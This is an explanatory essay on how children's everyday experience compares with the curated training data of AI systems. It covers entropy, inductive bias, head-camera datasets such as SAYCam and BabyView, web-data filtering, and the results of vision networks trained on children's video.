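# Learning from everyday experience: how children and machines differ, and whether the difference limits AI

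## What does it mean to say that a child learns from random experience and a machine does not?

Children learn to see, speak and predict what will happen next from everyday experience, the unselected stream of sights, sounds and events they meet in ordinary life. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from curated data, which is training data that people have chosen, filtered, labelled or ordered to make learning easier. Some researchers conclude that present machines lack an ability every infant has, and that this lack limits what AI can become. People often express this by saying that a child can learn from "random" experience and a machine cannot. Whether that is true depends heavily on what "random" means. In one sense of the word, children cannot learn from random experience either.

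The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared children and machines before AI was an established field. He had proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and wanted to know how to build a machine that would succeed. He estimated that programming an adult mind by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, based on his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. An adult mind, he wrote, is the product of its state at birth, its education, and other experience that would not be called education. He therefore suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the program could be short because a newborn's brain was like a notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

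The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2019) remarked in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that readers of Turing's paper usually stop before this passage. Its details matter because they show that Turing's child machine learns from a teacher rather than from everyday experience. Turing thought rewards and punishments alone would convey too little, so he added a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. For a machine with good sense organs, he imagined someone pointing at things and naming them, which in modern terms is curated data. His plan does not use the "other experience" on his list.

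### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Each setting of the weights gives a different function from inputs to outputs, and learning means finding a good setting, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

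Suppose a network has to name the animal in a photograph. It takes in the numbers that encode the pixels and outputs a probability for each possible name. If the photograph shows a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, a formula called the loss turns that shortfall into a single number, the error. A procedure called back-propagation then works backwards through the network and computes, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next photographs. Training repeats this cycle a great many times.

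Low error on the photographs used to train the network is of little use, so engineers hold some photographs back and test the network on those. Success on new cases is called generalisation, and it is what people usually mean when they say someone has learned something.

In the example, a person had to label the picture "cat". Self-supervised learning needs no human labels because the system predicts hidden parts of its own input. With text, the hidden part is often the next word; with video, it may be a masked patch of the image. The cycle of prediction, error and update is the same. Self-supervised learning does not by itself remove curation, since somebody may still have chosen the documents or videos the system trains on.

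Comparisons between children and machines often refer to sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do* (Scientific American, 2017), Gopnik wrote that computers often needed millions of examples to sort objects that people can classify after a few. That was a claim about how much data the image recognisers of the time needed. Needing a thousand times more of the same experience than a child does is different from being unable to use that experience at all, but people often confuse the two in arguments about children and machines.

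Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate it with a shopper who has tasted some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness which of the others will be good. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other. Countless boundaries would separate the good tasted mangoes from the bad ones, but they give different predictions for the rest. A learner restricted to straight lines will pick one boundary, and a learner that may draw any curve will pick another. Both boundaries fit the tasted mangoes, so the choice between them has to come from the learner's inductive bias.

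### What "random" can mean

In its strictest sense, "random" means pure noise, and the standard example is a fair coin. Information theory, which Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), gives a way to score predictions of such noise. A learner that assigned probability q to whatever then happened receives a penalty of −log₂ q bits. The penalty is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty, one bit for a probability of one half, and large for a confident mistake.

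A learner that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of exactly one bit on every toss of a fair coin. If it sees a run of heads and raises the probability to 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does. Each happens half the time, so the average rises to 1.74 bits. Any other departure from 0.5 also pushes the average above one bit. This one-bit minimum is the Shannon entropy of the coin, which Nautilus' *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* (2022) describes as an "inviolable floor". The learner's expected loss on the next thousand tosses is at least a thousand bits whether it has watched ten tosses before or ten million, because all it can learn from them is that the coin is fair.

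Patterns reduce the minimum number of bits a learner needs. A learner that knows the odds needs 0.88 bits a toss for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and none for a coin with two heads. Letters drawn evenly from the English alphabet take 4.7 bits each. For letters in real English words, Nautilus reports Shannon's figure of 2.62 bits, because some letters are common and one letter gives clues to the next. For example, u nearly always follows q. A learner can therefore save about two bits a letter by studying English.

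*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether networks can fit labels that have no relation to the pictures. The experimenters took CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A standard image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but it scored 9.78% on the test photographs, about the same as guessing. The same network, trained with the same settings on the true labels, also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

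The networks had memorised the labels, which taught them nothing about new pictures. The result surprised theorists, who had expected training on meaningless labels to fail visibly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found much the same with language models. GPT-type models trained on strings of uniformly random symbols stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised particular passages less and learned general patterns instead. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence that a machine has learned, including when the data are a recording of a child's day.

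If "random" means noise, the claim about children and machines is trivial. A child who watched television static for a year would be no better at predicting the next flicker than a network trained on the same static.

Whether data is noise, however, depends partly on the learner. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, yet no learner with realistic computing power can tell its output from coin tosses without the secret starting value. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) divide the information in data into a part that a learner with limited computing power cannot predict and a part that it can extract as reusable structure, which they call epiplexity. Photographs of animals contain plenty of such structure. Randomly shuffling their pixels produces images with high entropy and almost nothing to learn. So in principle, a child could find structure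 in a stream of data where a particular machine finds none, or the other way round. That would be a discovery about the two learners and what each can compute.

Everyday experience is unselected, but it has structure. Nobody arranges a kitchen to teach an infant, yet cups fall when someone pushes them off the table, and a chair's appearance changes in a regular way as the child crawls round it. Zhang and colleagues' scrambled training set, by contrast, consisted of carefully chosen photographs with purely random labels. If "random" means unselected, the claim becomes worth arguing about, because it raises the question of whether a machine can find the regularities when nobody has picked out the clear views, thrown away the blurred ones or evened out how often each thing appears.

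The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner, human or artificial, could generalize from experience without an inductive bias. David Wolpert proved one of them, which concerns yes-or-no problems, in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that, averaged over all possible problems of this type, every learner scores 50% on examples it has not seen. In the mango example, for every possible world in which an untasted mango is good, there is another in which it is bad and all the mangoes tasted so far are the same. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right in one world and wrong in the other, so it averages 50% across the two.

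Goldblum and colleagues disagree with people who read the theorem as proof that every task needs its own special-purpose learner. An average over all possible problems covers data that are almost entirely patternless, much like coin tosses, whereas real-world data are highly compressible, meaning they are full of patterns. They also found that a network's bias can be useful on data very different from the kind it was designed for. They rearranged tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for pictures, and found that the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random labels. They think a general preference for simple patterns explains much of this.

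Researchers disagree about how much simplicity can explain. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length, a common measure of a trained model's simplicity, depends on the language used to describe the model, and they know of no theorem that ties an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. While that question remains open, we cannot tell from theory alone whether a network's biases suit everyday experience, but theory does show that a learner must have some biases. A child who learns from unselected experience must therefore bring some biases to it, just as Turing's notebook needs some mechanism as well as blank sheets.

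People also call a child's experience random because what the child hears rarely matches what the child sees. A father says "shoe" while his daughter is looking at the dog, or her mother talks about a grandmother who is in another city. The speech and the scenes both have plenty of structure, but they are only loosely paired, and a learner needs that pairing for grounding, which means linking words to the things and events they refer to.

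Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments is a rough model of this. They gave each label a probability p of being swapped for a random class. Test errors rose steadily with p and reached the level of guessing only as p approached 1. The networks memorised the wrong labels but still learned from the signal that remained. When p is 0.8, a picture of a cat carries the label "cat" 28% of the time (0.2 plus a tenth of 0.8) and each of the nine other labels 8% of the time. Although most of the labels are wrong, the right one is still more than three times as common as any other, so a learner that sees enough cats can find it.

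However, the analogy makes the learner's task look too easy, because Zhang and colleagues spread their errors evenly. If parents say "bath" mostly while the child is still looking at her toys, the mismatches consistently point to the wrong object, and more data of the same sort will only strengthen the mistake unless some bias or other clue corrects it. The difficulty of learning from loose pairings depends on how systematic the mismatches are as well as how many there are.

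### From a difference in learning to a limit on AI

The argument that runs from these differences to a limit on AI has no standard wording. Its usual parts fit together as follows.

1. Children acquire sight, language and common sense from unselected experience, in which words and things are often out of step.
2. Current machines cannot acquire these abilities from such experience.
3. Broad capability requires being able to learn in this way.
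4. AI of the current kind is therefore limited in what it can do.

Gopnik made nearly all of this argument in her article for Scientific American. She wrote that children acquire a great deal of knowledge with little input from teachers or parents, while the most powerful computers of 2017 could not learn as well as a five-year-old. She added that people should remember the mysterious powers of the human mind when they hear that AI is an existential threat. She did not state the third premise. In the same passage, she acknowledged that growth in data and computing power could have momentous consequences even without any conceptual revolution, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that premise. People still use this form of reasoning, though her description of the technology is out of date.

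The argument holds only if "experience" means the same thing throughout. Showing that children learn from family life and that nothing can learn from noise does not compare the child with the machine. The second premise is also that machines cannot learn from random experience, while the plainest evidence shows only that they do not. Developers curate data because doing so produces better systems for the money, but the same networks might still learn something from raw experience. Testing this requires training them on it, as researchers have begun to do with recordings of children's lives.

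The third premise is the most sweeping, because it rules out every other route to broad capability. Other routes do exist in narrow domains. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without human data. Finzi and colleagues point out that it started with only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm. This example weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and most of what people do has neither.

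There are three main replies to the argument. Some researchers see a difference in kind between how children and machines learn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), for example, argues that people do the machine's learning for it. Others see a difference of degree, and think machines can learn from everyday experience but need more of it than a child does, or learn less from it. A third group accepts that children and machines learn in different ways but denies that this limits what machines can do, because a machine may reach the same abilities, or greater ones, in a way that no child does.

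## How random is a child's experience, and how selected is a machine's?

To test whether a machine can learn from everyday experience, researchers need a record of that experience. Developmental psychologists make one by putting a small camera on a child's head, which records egocentric video, meaning video that shows roughly what the wearer sees. Two collections that other researchers can reuse, SAYCam and BabyView, are large enough both to measure how orderly a child's surroundings are and to train machines on them.

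### What the cameras recorded and what they missed

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) followed three children, Sam in Australia and Alice and Asa in the United States, from the age of six to eight months until they were two or two and a half. Each child wore a camera with a fisheye lens for about two hours a week. The plan was to film one session at a fixed time and another at a random time, but family life interfered with this schedule. Most of Asa's recordings were made between 7 and 10 in the morning. When a child kept refusing to wear the camera, the parents put it down nearby and filmed from there. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) reports 221 hours from Sam, 141 from Alice and 137 from Asa, which add up to 499, though other published totals are as low as 400.

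Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, recorded in more homes. Thirty-one families attached a sports camera to a child's safety helmet, and by the 2025 release they had recorded 868 hours of video from children aged five months to just over three years. SAYCam's pictures often cut off the child's hands, so Long and colleagues turned their camera upright, which lets one picture show both an adult's face and the toy the child is holding. A motion sensor also records how the head moves. The researchers asked families for at least 45 minutes of video a week and paid them by the minute.

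These recordings cover only a small part of a childhood. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) estimate that 868 hours is about three months of waking life, and BabyView's hours come from many children. If a toddler is awake for twelve hours a day, SAYCam's two hours a week cover a little over 2% of the child's waking time.

Even in the hours they recorded, the cameras did not capture touch, taste, smell or the weight of a cup. A head camera films everything in front of the child, but only an eye tracker can show which part the child looked at. In eye-tracking studies, faces receive between 2% and 12% of children's visual attention, according to *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* (2026). Those studies usually last only minutes because the equipment needs a researcher to run it.

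The parents also helped select the experience that a machine trained on this footage learns from. They chose when to film, and BabyView families could delete any clip for six months afterwards. BabyView has no footage of bath times, and Sullivan and colleagues left out videos in which an identifiable person had not agreed to appear. The families are not typical either. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists, and none of their children had a sibling during the recordings. In BabyView, 24 of the 31 families have a parent with a graduate degree, and the average income among those who reported it is about $232,000. A child who shares a small flat with four brothers may see and hear quite different things.

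### A few things, seen again and again

In the BabyView footage, chairs and toys turned up constantly, while most other things hardly appeared. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus*. They took one frame from every second of video, over three million in all, and ran an object detector on them, a network that draws a box round each thing it recognises and names it. They limited the detector to 288 nouns from a standard checklist of children's early words.

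The team checked the detector by hand on 100 frames. About 71% of its detections were correct, and it found 81% of the objects present. These errors could badly distort the figure for penguins, but they can hardly explain why there are so many chairs. Clerkin and colleagues (2017) had already found a heavy skew in mealtime videos of eight infants, in which people labelled the objects.

Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* that children often see objects at odd angles, in heavy clutter or half hidden behind other objects. Animals mostly appear as depictions, such as drawings in books. Even so, broad groups such as animals and food stood out more clearly in the children's views than in standard photographs of the same things. Messy views may therefore contain some information, missing from clean photographs,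 about which things belong together.

Within a category, a child mostly sees one or two particular objects. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of everything her one-year-old son saw that the family called "duck". A toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser dominated, and she worried that nobody could form a general idea of ducks from that. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked whether her son was unusual. They took an image every five seconds from head-camera video of 87 mealtimes, recorded by 14 infants aged seven to eleven months, and had people identify each individual cup, spoon, chair and so on. On average, the most common object made up 48% of an infant's views of its category, and the top three made up 78%. At those rates, two randomly chosen views of a category would both show the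 most common object nearly a quarter of the time.

The repeated views vary, because the same cup may be upright on a tray, upside down on the floor or mostly hidden in a dishwasher. To measure this, Ramirez and colleagues compared the colours in every pair of an infant's images of a category and linked the most similar 10% of pairs. About 20% of the images had no links, compared with 50% when the researchers shuffled the category labels among the images. Pictures taken close together in time look alike, so the researchers also shuffled the labels in half-minute blocks, which left 43% of images without links. An infant's views of cups therefore form clusters of similar pictures, with links between the clusters.

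Ramirez and colleagues also built small artificial training sets with this mixture of near-repeats and very different views, and found that the mixture helped a machine recognise new objects after limited training. The right kind of repetition may therefore help a learner, although this evidence comes from the artificial sets and not from the infants' own video.

Everyday experience also comes in long runs of similar scenes. The average mealtime in these recordings lasted eleven minutes. Long and colleagues sampled BabyView at five frames a second to train their networks, and at that rate an eleven-minute meal yields more than 3,000 pictures of much the same table. Training programs normally shuffle their examples so that each adjustment of the weights draws on many unrelated pictures, whereas children get their experience in the order it happens.

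### From faces to hands

What a child sees changes with age. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) documented one such change using 143 hours of head-camera video, and *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) summarises this line of work. Newborns and two-year-olds have people in view equally often, because neither can be left alone. But infants under three months have faces in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet and with both eyes showing. By the first birthday, this has dropped to about six minutes. One- and two-year-olds see other people's hands instead, and in over 85% of the images that contain hands, the hands are touching or moving an object.

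Much of this follows from what a child's body can do. *What have we learned about infant visual attention* (2025) explains that young infants spend much of their time looking at whoever is holding them, and that their view widens as they gain control of their heads and posture. *An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (2024) compared head-camera images from ten infants aged three to thirteen weeks with images from ten adults, and found that the infants' scenes were simpler, mostly containing few edges at few orientations. SAYCam and BabyView both begin at five months or later, so a machine trained on them misses this early stage, which may or may not matter for learning.

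Long, Kachergis and colleagues (2021) found less change in *Characterizing the object categories two children see and interact with*, and were surprised by how steady the broad contents of the view remained as the two children grew. The sample is small, and the findings may be compatible anyway, since "people" can stay equally common while their faces give way to their hands. The evidence for the shift is also limited. For example, the 22 infants in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* came from middle-class families in one Indiana county, and none regularly attended a day-care centre, where there would be more faces.

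### How caregivers shape the input

Adults influence nearly all of the sequence of a child's experiences, though nobody plans it as a course of lessons. They decide where the child sits, what is within reach and when lunch is.

Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, had the 14 infants wear cameras with microphones at home during several parts of the day. They did not tell the parents that they were studying meals or object names, so the parents had no reason to act differently. From 67 hours of video, they extracted every stretch in which food was present or anyone was eating. These 87 mealtime stretches total about 16 hours, nearly a quarter of the video.

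Ramirez and colleagues found that within a single meal, the most common object in a category accounted for 61% of the views of that category, and the top three accounted for 92%. Infants encounter food or dishes about five times a day, so they see the same bowl and chair repeatedly, with small variations. Long and colleagues suggest that such a familiar setting could help a child learn about a rare item that appears in it, such as a pomegranate.

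The talk that goes with these scenes is much less tidy. Clerkin and Smith found that people seldom name some objects that are constantly in view. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) scored how well speech matches the picture across all of BabyView and found the match close to random.

*EgoActive*, a paper on wearable sensors for infants, describes extensive research showing that adults adjust their voices and faces to what an infant can take in. The short utterances in BabyView are weak evidence that parents also simplify their speech for the child's benefit. Lin and colleagues report an average of five words per utterance in BabyView, compared with thirteen in instructional videos from the web. But the average is only four in Ego4D, a collection of head-camera video from adults going about their own activities, so short utterances are evidently normal when people talk while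 doing something else.

Joint attention, in which an adult and a child attend to the same thing, can do more to settle what a word refers to. Caregivers create it by pointing at things, looking at them and handling them. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) suggests that handling might matter most. Researchers tracked infants' eyes as they watched scenes that other children's head cameras had filmed while a parent was naming something. The infants looked at only a few of the visible objects, and neither hearing the name nor already knowing it seemed to guide them. They were much more likely to look at the named object when it was large and near the centre of the picture. If the same is true at home, holding a cup up in front of a child does more to teach "cup" than saying the word from across the room.

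When a parent and child read a picture book together, the child's data is even more curated. An illustrator has drawn the giraffe clearly, a publisher has put it on its own page, and the parent points to it and says its name. Most of the animals in BabyView are depictions, so part of what a child knows about animals probably comes from material made for children.

All of this evidence is about the input. It does not show how much of a child's learning depends on the help, and a child who got less help might learn nearly as well.

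### How developers select training data

Unlike a child, AI developers start with far more material than they want to use. Developers of language models usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Many of these pages are advertising, lists of links or copies of other pages.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) described in full how they turned this archive into training data. They started with 96 snapshots of the web, extracted the text, and discarded pages that came from blocked addresses or were not in English. They then used simple rules to remove text with obvious flaws, such as a line repeated many times. Next they deduplicated each snapshot, keeping one page from each group of nearly identical pages. About 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained.

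To measure what stricter filtering would add, they had a language model grade several hundred thousand pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier to imitate those grades, ran it over the whole collection and kept only pages that scored 3 or more, which removed about 92% of the text. They then trained models of the same design on equal amounts of text from before and after this step. The stricter filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing gets 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

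These gains are large for a change that adds no new text. But they are on exam questions, and the filter favours pages that resemble lessons. It might do little for a model that had to follow a conversation in a kitchen.

When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, and not just within each one, the models did not improve. This eliminated about nine tenths of the oldest snapshot, and the tenth that remained was worse training data than the text they had removed. One likely reason is that good pages stay online and so appear in many snapshots, which would make repetition a sign of quality.

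Developers also decide how much of each source a model trains on. OpenAI's training run for the language model GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For models that connect pictures with words, developers often use a network already trained to match images with captions to score each pair, and drop the pairs that score badly. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) relied partly on this method to cut 12.8 billion pairs from the web to 1.4 billion. The method removes pairs in which the words only loosely match the picture, while much of what a child hears only loosely matches what the child sees.

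Even without any filtering, web text would be a selected record of the world. People write about a cup that broke but hardly ever about one that stayed where they put it, though a child sees far more of the second kind. Writers also have to put what happened into words, and they leave out the rest. Photographs are selected too, because the photographer chose what to point the camera at and which pictures to share. Long and colleagues note that a transcript of family talk also gives a machine some help, since the stream of sound has already been divided into words.

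### How far "random" and "curated" fit

A child's experience is random only in the loose sense that hardly anyone selects it for teaching. Adults constantly select it for other reasons, such as safety, convenience and habit, which makes it far more regular than a random sample of the world. "Curated" describes a machine's data better than "random" describes a child's experience, but it covers everything from photographs that people labelled one at a time to trillions of words that passed an automatic filter and that nobody has read.

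The two kinds of data differ most in what they repeat. Deduplication removes near-copies, so a language model trains on an enormous variety of text and goes through most of it only a few times. A child sees one cup thousands of times, in one kitchen, and may see only a handful of other cups. A machine might do badly on a child's video because the video has so little variety, even if the lack of selection does no harm. Aw and colleagues suggest camera shake, blur and hidden objects as further possible causes. A poor score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, so researchers have to change one property of the data at a time, for example by comparing a network trained on video from one home with the same network trained on an equal number of hours from many homes.

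## Can a machine learn to see from recordings of a child's life?

Psychologists argued about what infants must be born with long before anyone could train a machine on video from a child's head camera. Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey hold that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn concepts that later learning builds on. One is the concept of an object as something that holds together, moves as a whole and still exists when out of sight. Empiricists, such as Jeffrey Elman and his co-authors in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), think that general learning mechanisms can produce such concepts if experience is rich enough.

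In an experiment that Philip Kellman and Spelke published in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had expected a single one. They showed no such preference when the rod behind the block had stayed still, so they seem to have seen the two visible ends as one object because the ends moved together. A core-knowledge theorist can attribute this to an inborn rule about objects, but an empiricist can answer that the infants learned the rule during the roughly one thousand hours they had already been awake.

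Training a network on a child's video is one way to test the empiricist's answer. If a network that starts without any concept of an object learns to pick out objects, inborn concepts are not necessary for that ability. Children might still be born with such concepts, even if they could have learned them. A failure would prove less, because a different network might succeed with the same video.

Aw and colleagues point out that "innate" can also mean two things. It can refer to learning machinery, such as a network's wiring and its training task, or to content, such as a ready-made concept of an object. Any learner needs some machinery, so the dispute is mostly about content.

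### What networks learned from one child's video

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on the video of each of the three SAYCam children, without labels. They cut each child's video into 288-second episodes, nearly 2,800 for Sam, and trained the network to identify which episode a frame came from. Blur and viewing angle change from second to second, but the room and the things in it mostly stay the same for minutes, so a network can do well at this task by picking out the features that stay the same through an episode.

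To find out what the network had learned, the researchers froze its weights and used labelled pictures to train a linear readout, a single layer that turns the network's output into a choice between categories. On 26 categories from Sam's video, such as cat, chair and foot, the networks sometimes did better than one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. Networks trained on Alice's or Asa's video also worked well on Sam's frames. After training on 27 toys of each kind, the readout could often recognise three new ones. However, the network's choice of "cat" tended to depend on an area larger than the cat, so it may have been using the surroundings as a clue.

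Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, repeated the exercise with larger networks and nine tests. Their best results came from DINO, a method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same picture. They scored each network relative to one trained on all of ImageNet, which they set at 100. The network trained on 194 hours of Sam's video averaged 69.7, and the networks trained on Alice's and Asa's video averaged 66.5 and 64.5.

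These figures slightly overstate how much the networks learned, because an untrained network with random weights scored 18.6. Measured from that baseline, Sam's network got about 63% of the way to the ImageNet network's score. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet also averaged 69.7. About 3.5 million frames from Sam's camera were therefore roughly as useful for these tests as 130,000 photographs that people had chosen, presumably because most of the frames were nearly identical to the ones next to them.

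Pooling all three children's recordings, 472 hours in total, raised the average only slightly, to 70.2. Training instead on 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips gave 74.5, and 200 hours from adults' head cameras gave 65.6. These collections differ in many ways, but the small differences in score suggest that a child's view is neither especially good nor especially bad material for this kind of learning.

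The networks had clear weaknesses with objects. They responded more to backgrounds than the ImageNet network did. Orhan and Lake also trained a network to complete pictures. When it was given only the top half of a dog, it continued the colour and rough outline but could not draw plausible legs. They concluded that an inborn ability to separate objects from their surroundings "may be unnecessary", but left open whether more video would be enough for a human-level understanding of objects.

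A poor score can also come from the learning method. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared several methods on the same 194 hours of Sam's video. With a DINO network, a linear readout identified 81% of toys from twelve categories. With VideoMAEv2, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of video, it identified 33%, while guessing would get about 8%. Hiding the parts of the picture that fall on the eye's blind spots and in the outer field of view, instead of random patches, raised VideoMAEv2's score to about 41%.

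In 2026, training on curated pictures still led to better object recognition than training on a child's video. When Lin and colleagues trained a later version of DINO on BabyView, its average score on object recognition was about 51, compared with about 66 when they trained it on a roughly comparable number of curated photographs.

All these results also depend on labels at the last step. In one version of the test on Sam's video, Orhan and colleagues trained their readout on about half of 58,000 labelled frames. No one gives a child a labelled training set for each visual task. The network may have learned useful distinctions without labels, but it needed labelled frames to apply them in the test.

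### Predicting a frame from a few patches

Aw and colleagues introduced the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) in April 2026 to try to do without those labels. Zero-shot means performing a task without training on it or being given examples of it. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action.

Each training example is two frames from a video, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The program divides each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and must predict the rest. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels.

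Suppose a red cup slides to the right between the two frames. The first frame shows the whole cup. In the second, one or two of the revealed patches may contain a bit of red in a new place. That is far too little to show what the cup looks like, so the network has to get the cup's appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out how far the cup has moved. The uneven masking therefore pushes the network to handle appearance and motion separately.

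Aw and colleagues tested how much seeing a few patches of the second frame helped the network by measuring its error only on the parts of that frame they never revealed. Revealing 1% of the patches reduced this error by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%. When they trained the network with 90% of both frames hidden, revealing 1% reduced the error by 55%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 82%.

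After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To get an answer from the network, a program makes one small change to the input, compares the network's predictions with and without the change, and combines the differences.

The simplest use is to track a point from one frame to the next. The program paints a small white dot on the point in the first frame and runs the network twice, with the dot and without it. The two predictions of the second frame differ most at the point's new position. The same method gives relative depth if the two frames come from two cameras placed side by side. Nearby things shift more between the two views than distant things, so the point with the larger shift is closer.

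Finding the outline of an object takes one more step. In one example, the first frame is a photograph of a cup on a table. For the second frame, the program gives the network only a patch from the side of the cup, moved about 30 pixels to the right, and unmoved blocks from the corners of the picture. The corner blocks indicate that the camera is still. Without them, the network might shift the entire scene, as if the patch had moved because of a turn of the head.

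The network now fills in everything else. In the video it trained on, the side of a cup rarely moved without its rim and handle, so the predicted frame should show the whole cup further to the right and the table where it was. The program measures how far each pixel has moved between the photograph and the prediction, and counts those that moved far enough as part of the cup. It repeats this in eight directions and combines the results. Infants in Kellman and Spelke's experiment seemed to use the same cue when they perceived the two ends of a rod as connected because the ends moved together, but here the network only predicts the movement.

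### What ZWM could do after 868 hours of children's video

Aw and colleagues trained two versions of ZWM, with 170 million and one billion parameters, each on 868 hours of recordings from BabyView. They compared both with specialised systems trained on labelled examples.

The smaller version chose correctly 94% of the time on relative depth and the larger one 89%, where guessing would get 50%. The test has only 103 upright examples, so the difference between the versions is about five answers. A specialised system that also used both camera views got every answer right.

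The motion test measured how accurately a system could find where points in one frame of a real video had gone in another. The score was the average accuracy over five tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels. The two versions scored 0.62 and 0.65. The best specialised system given the same two frames scored 0.63, but one that could follow the points through the whole video scored 0.75.

For outlines, the score is the area the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 1,000 pixels and they overlap on 667, together they cover 1,333, so the score is 667 divided by 1,333, or about 0.5. Both versions scored about 0.50. SAM2, a strong specialised system, scored 0.62.

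ZWM's advantage was clear in motion and depth, but less so in outlines. A network trained on the same children's video with DINOv3, a recent relative of the method in Orhan and Lake's study, scored 0.48 on outlines without labels, using a simple method to group similar patches. It scored 0.52 at twice the resolution. Aw and colleagues helped this network by choosing the settings that worked best on the test. Even so, it scored 0.35 on motion and 73% on depth.

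They also built a test of simple physics from 100 pairs of photographs, in which a hand pushes, pulls or lifts things on a table. The network received the starting picture, the hand's new position and some unchanged background, and had to predict what happened to the objects, such as whether a pushed toy moves in one piece or whether something falls when it loses its support. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, so a model that always predicted no change would score zero. ZWM got about 95% right.

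V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, also learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, but it predicts features that a network computes from them instead of pixels. When Aw and colleagues trained this design on the children's video in BabyView, it got 37% right on this test, so most of its predictions were closer to the starting picture than to what happened. The released version, which had trained on far more varied video, got 96%.

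Despite this striking failure on physics, V-JEPA2 did learn something from the children's recordings. With a labelled readout, the version trained on BabyView correctly identified 53% of ImageNet photographs among a thousand categories. It also did better than the released version on depth (68% against 47%) and outlines (0.37 against 0.25). Aw and colleagues used the default training settings, and adjusting them for a smaller, more repetitive collection might give better results. The physics failure is evidence against one training method on this data, and ZWM's success shows that the video itself was not the obstacle.

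### One child, in order

The most demanding version of ZWM trained on 132 hours of video from one child between nine and thirty months of age, about eleven days of waking life. On most of the tests, it performed about as well as the version trained on 868 hours from 34 children. The amount and variety of video therefore don't seem to matter very much for these abilities, at least in that range. A cup moves in much the same way in any kitchen, but recognising cups in general may need more variety. Orhan and Lake's networks were weakest where an object appeared against new backgrounds.

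Variety still helped somewhat. When Aw and colleagues trained the billion-parameter version on about 7,000 hours of mixed video, its score for outlines rose from 0.50 to 0.61 and its score for motion from 0.65 to 0.74. The smaller version's score for outlines rose only from 0.50 to 0.52.

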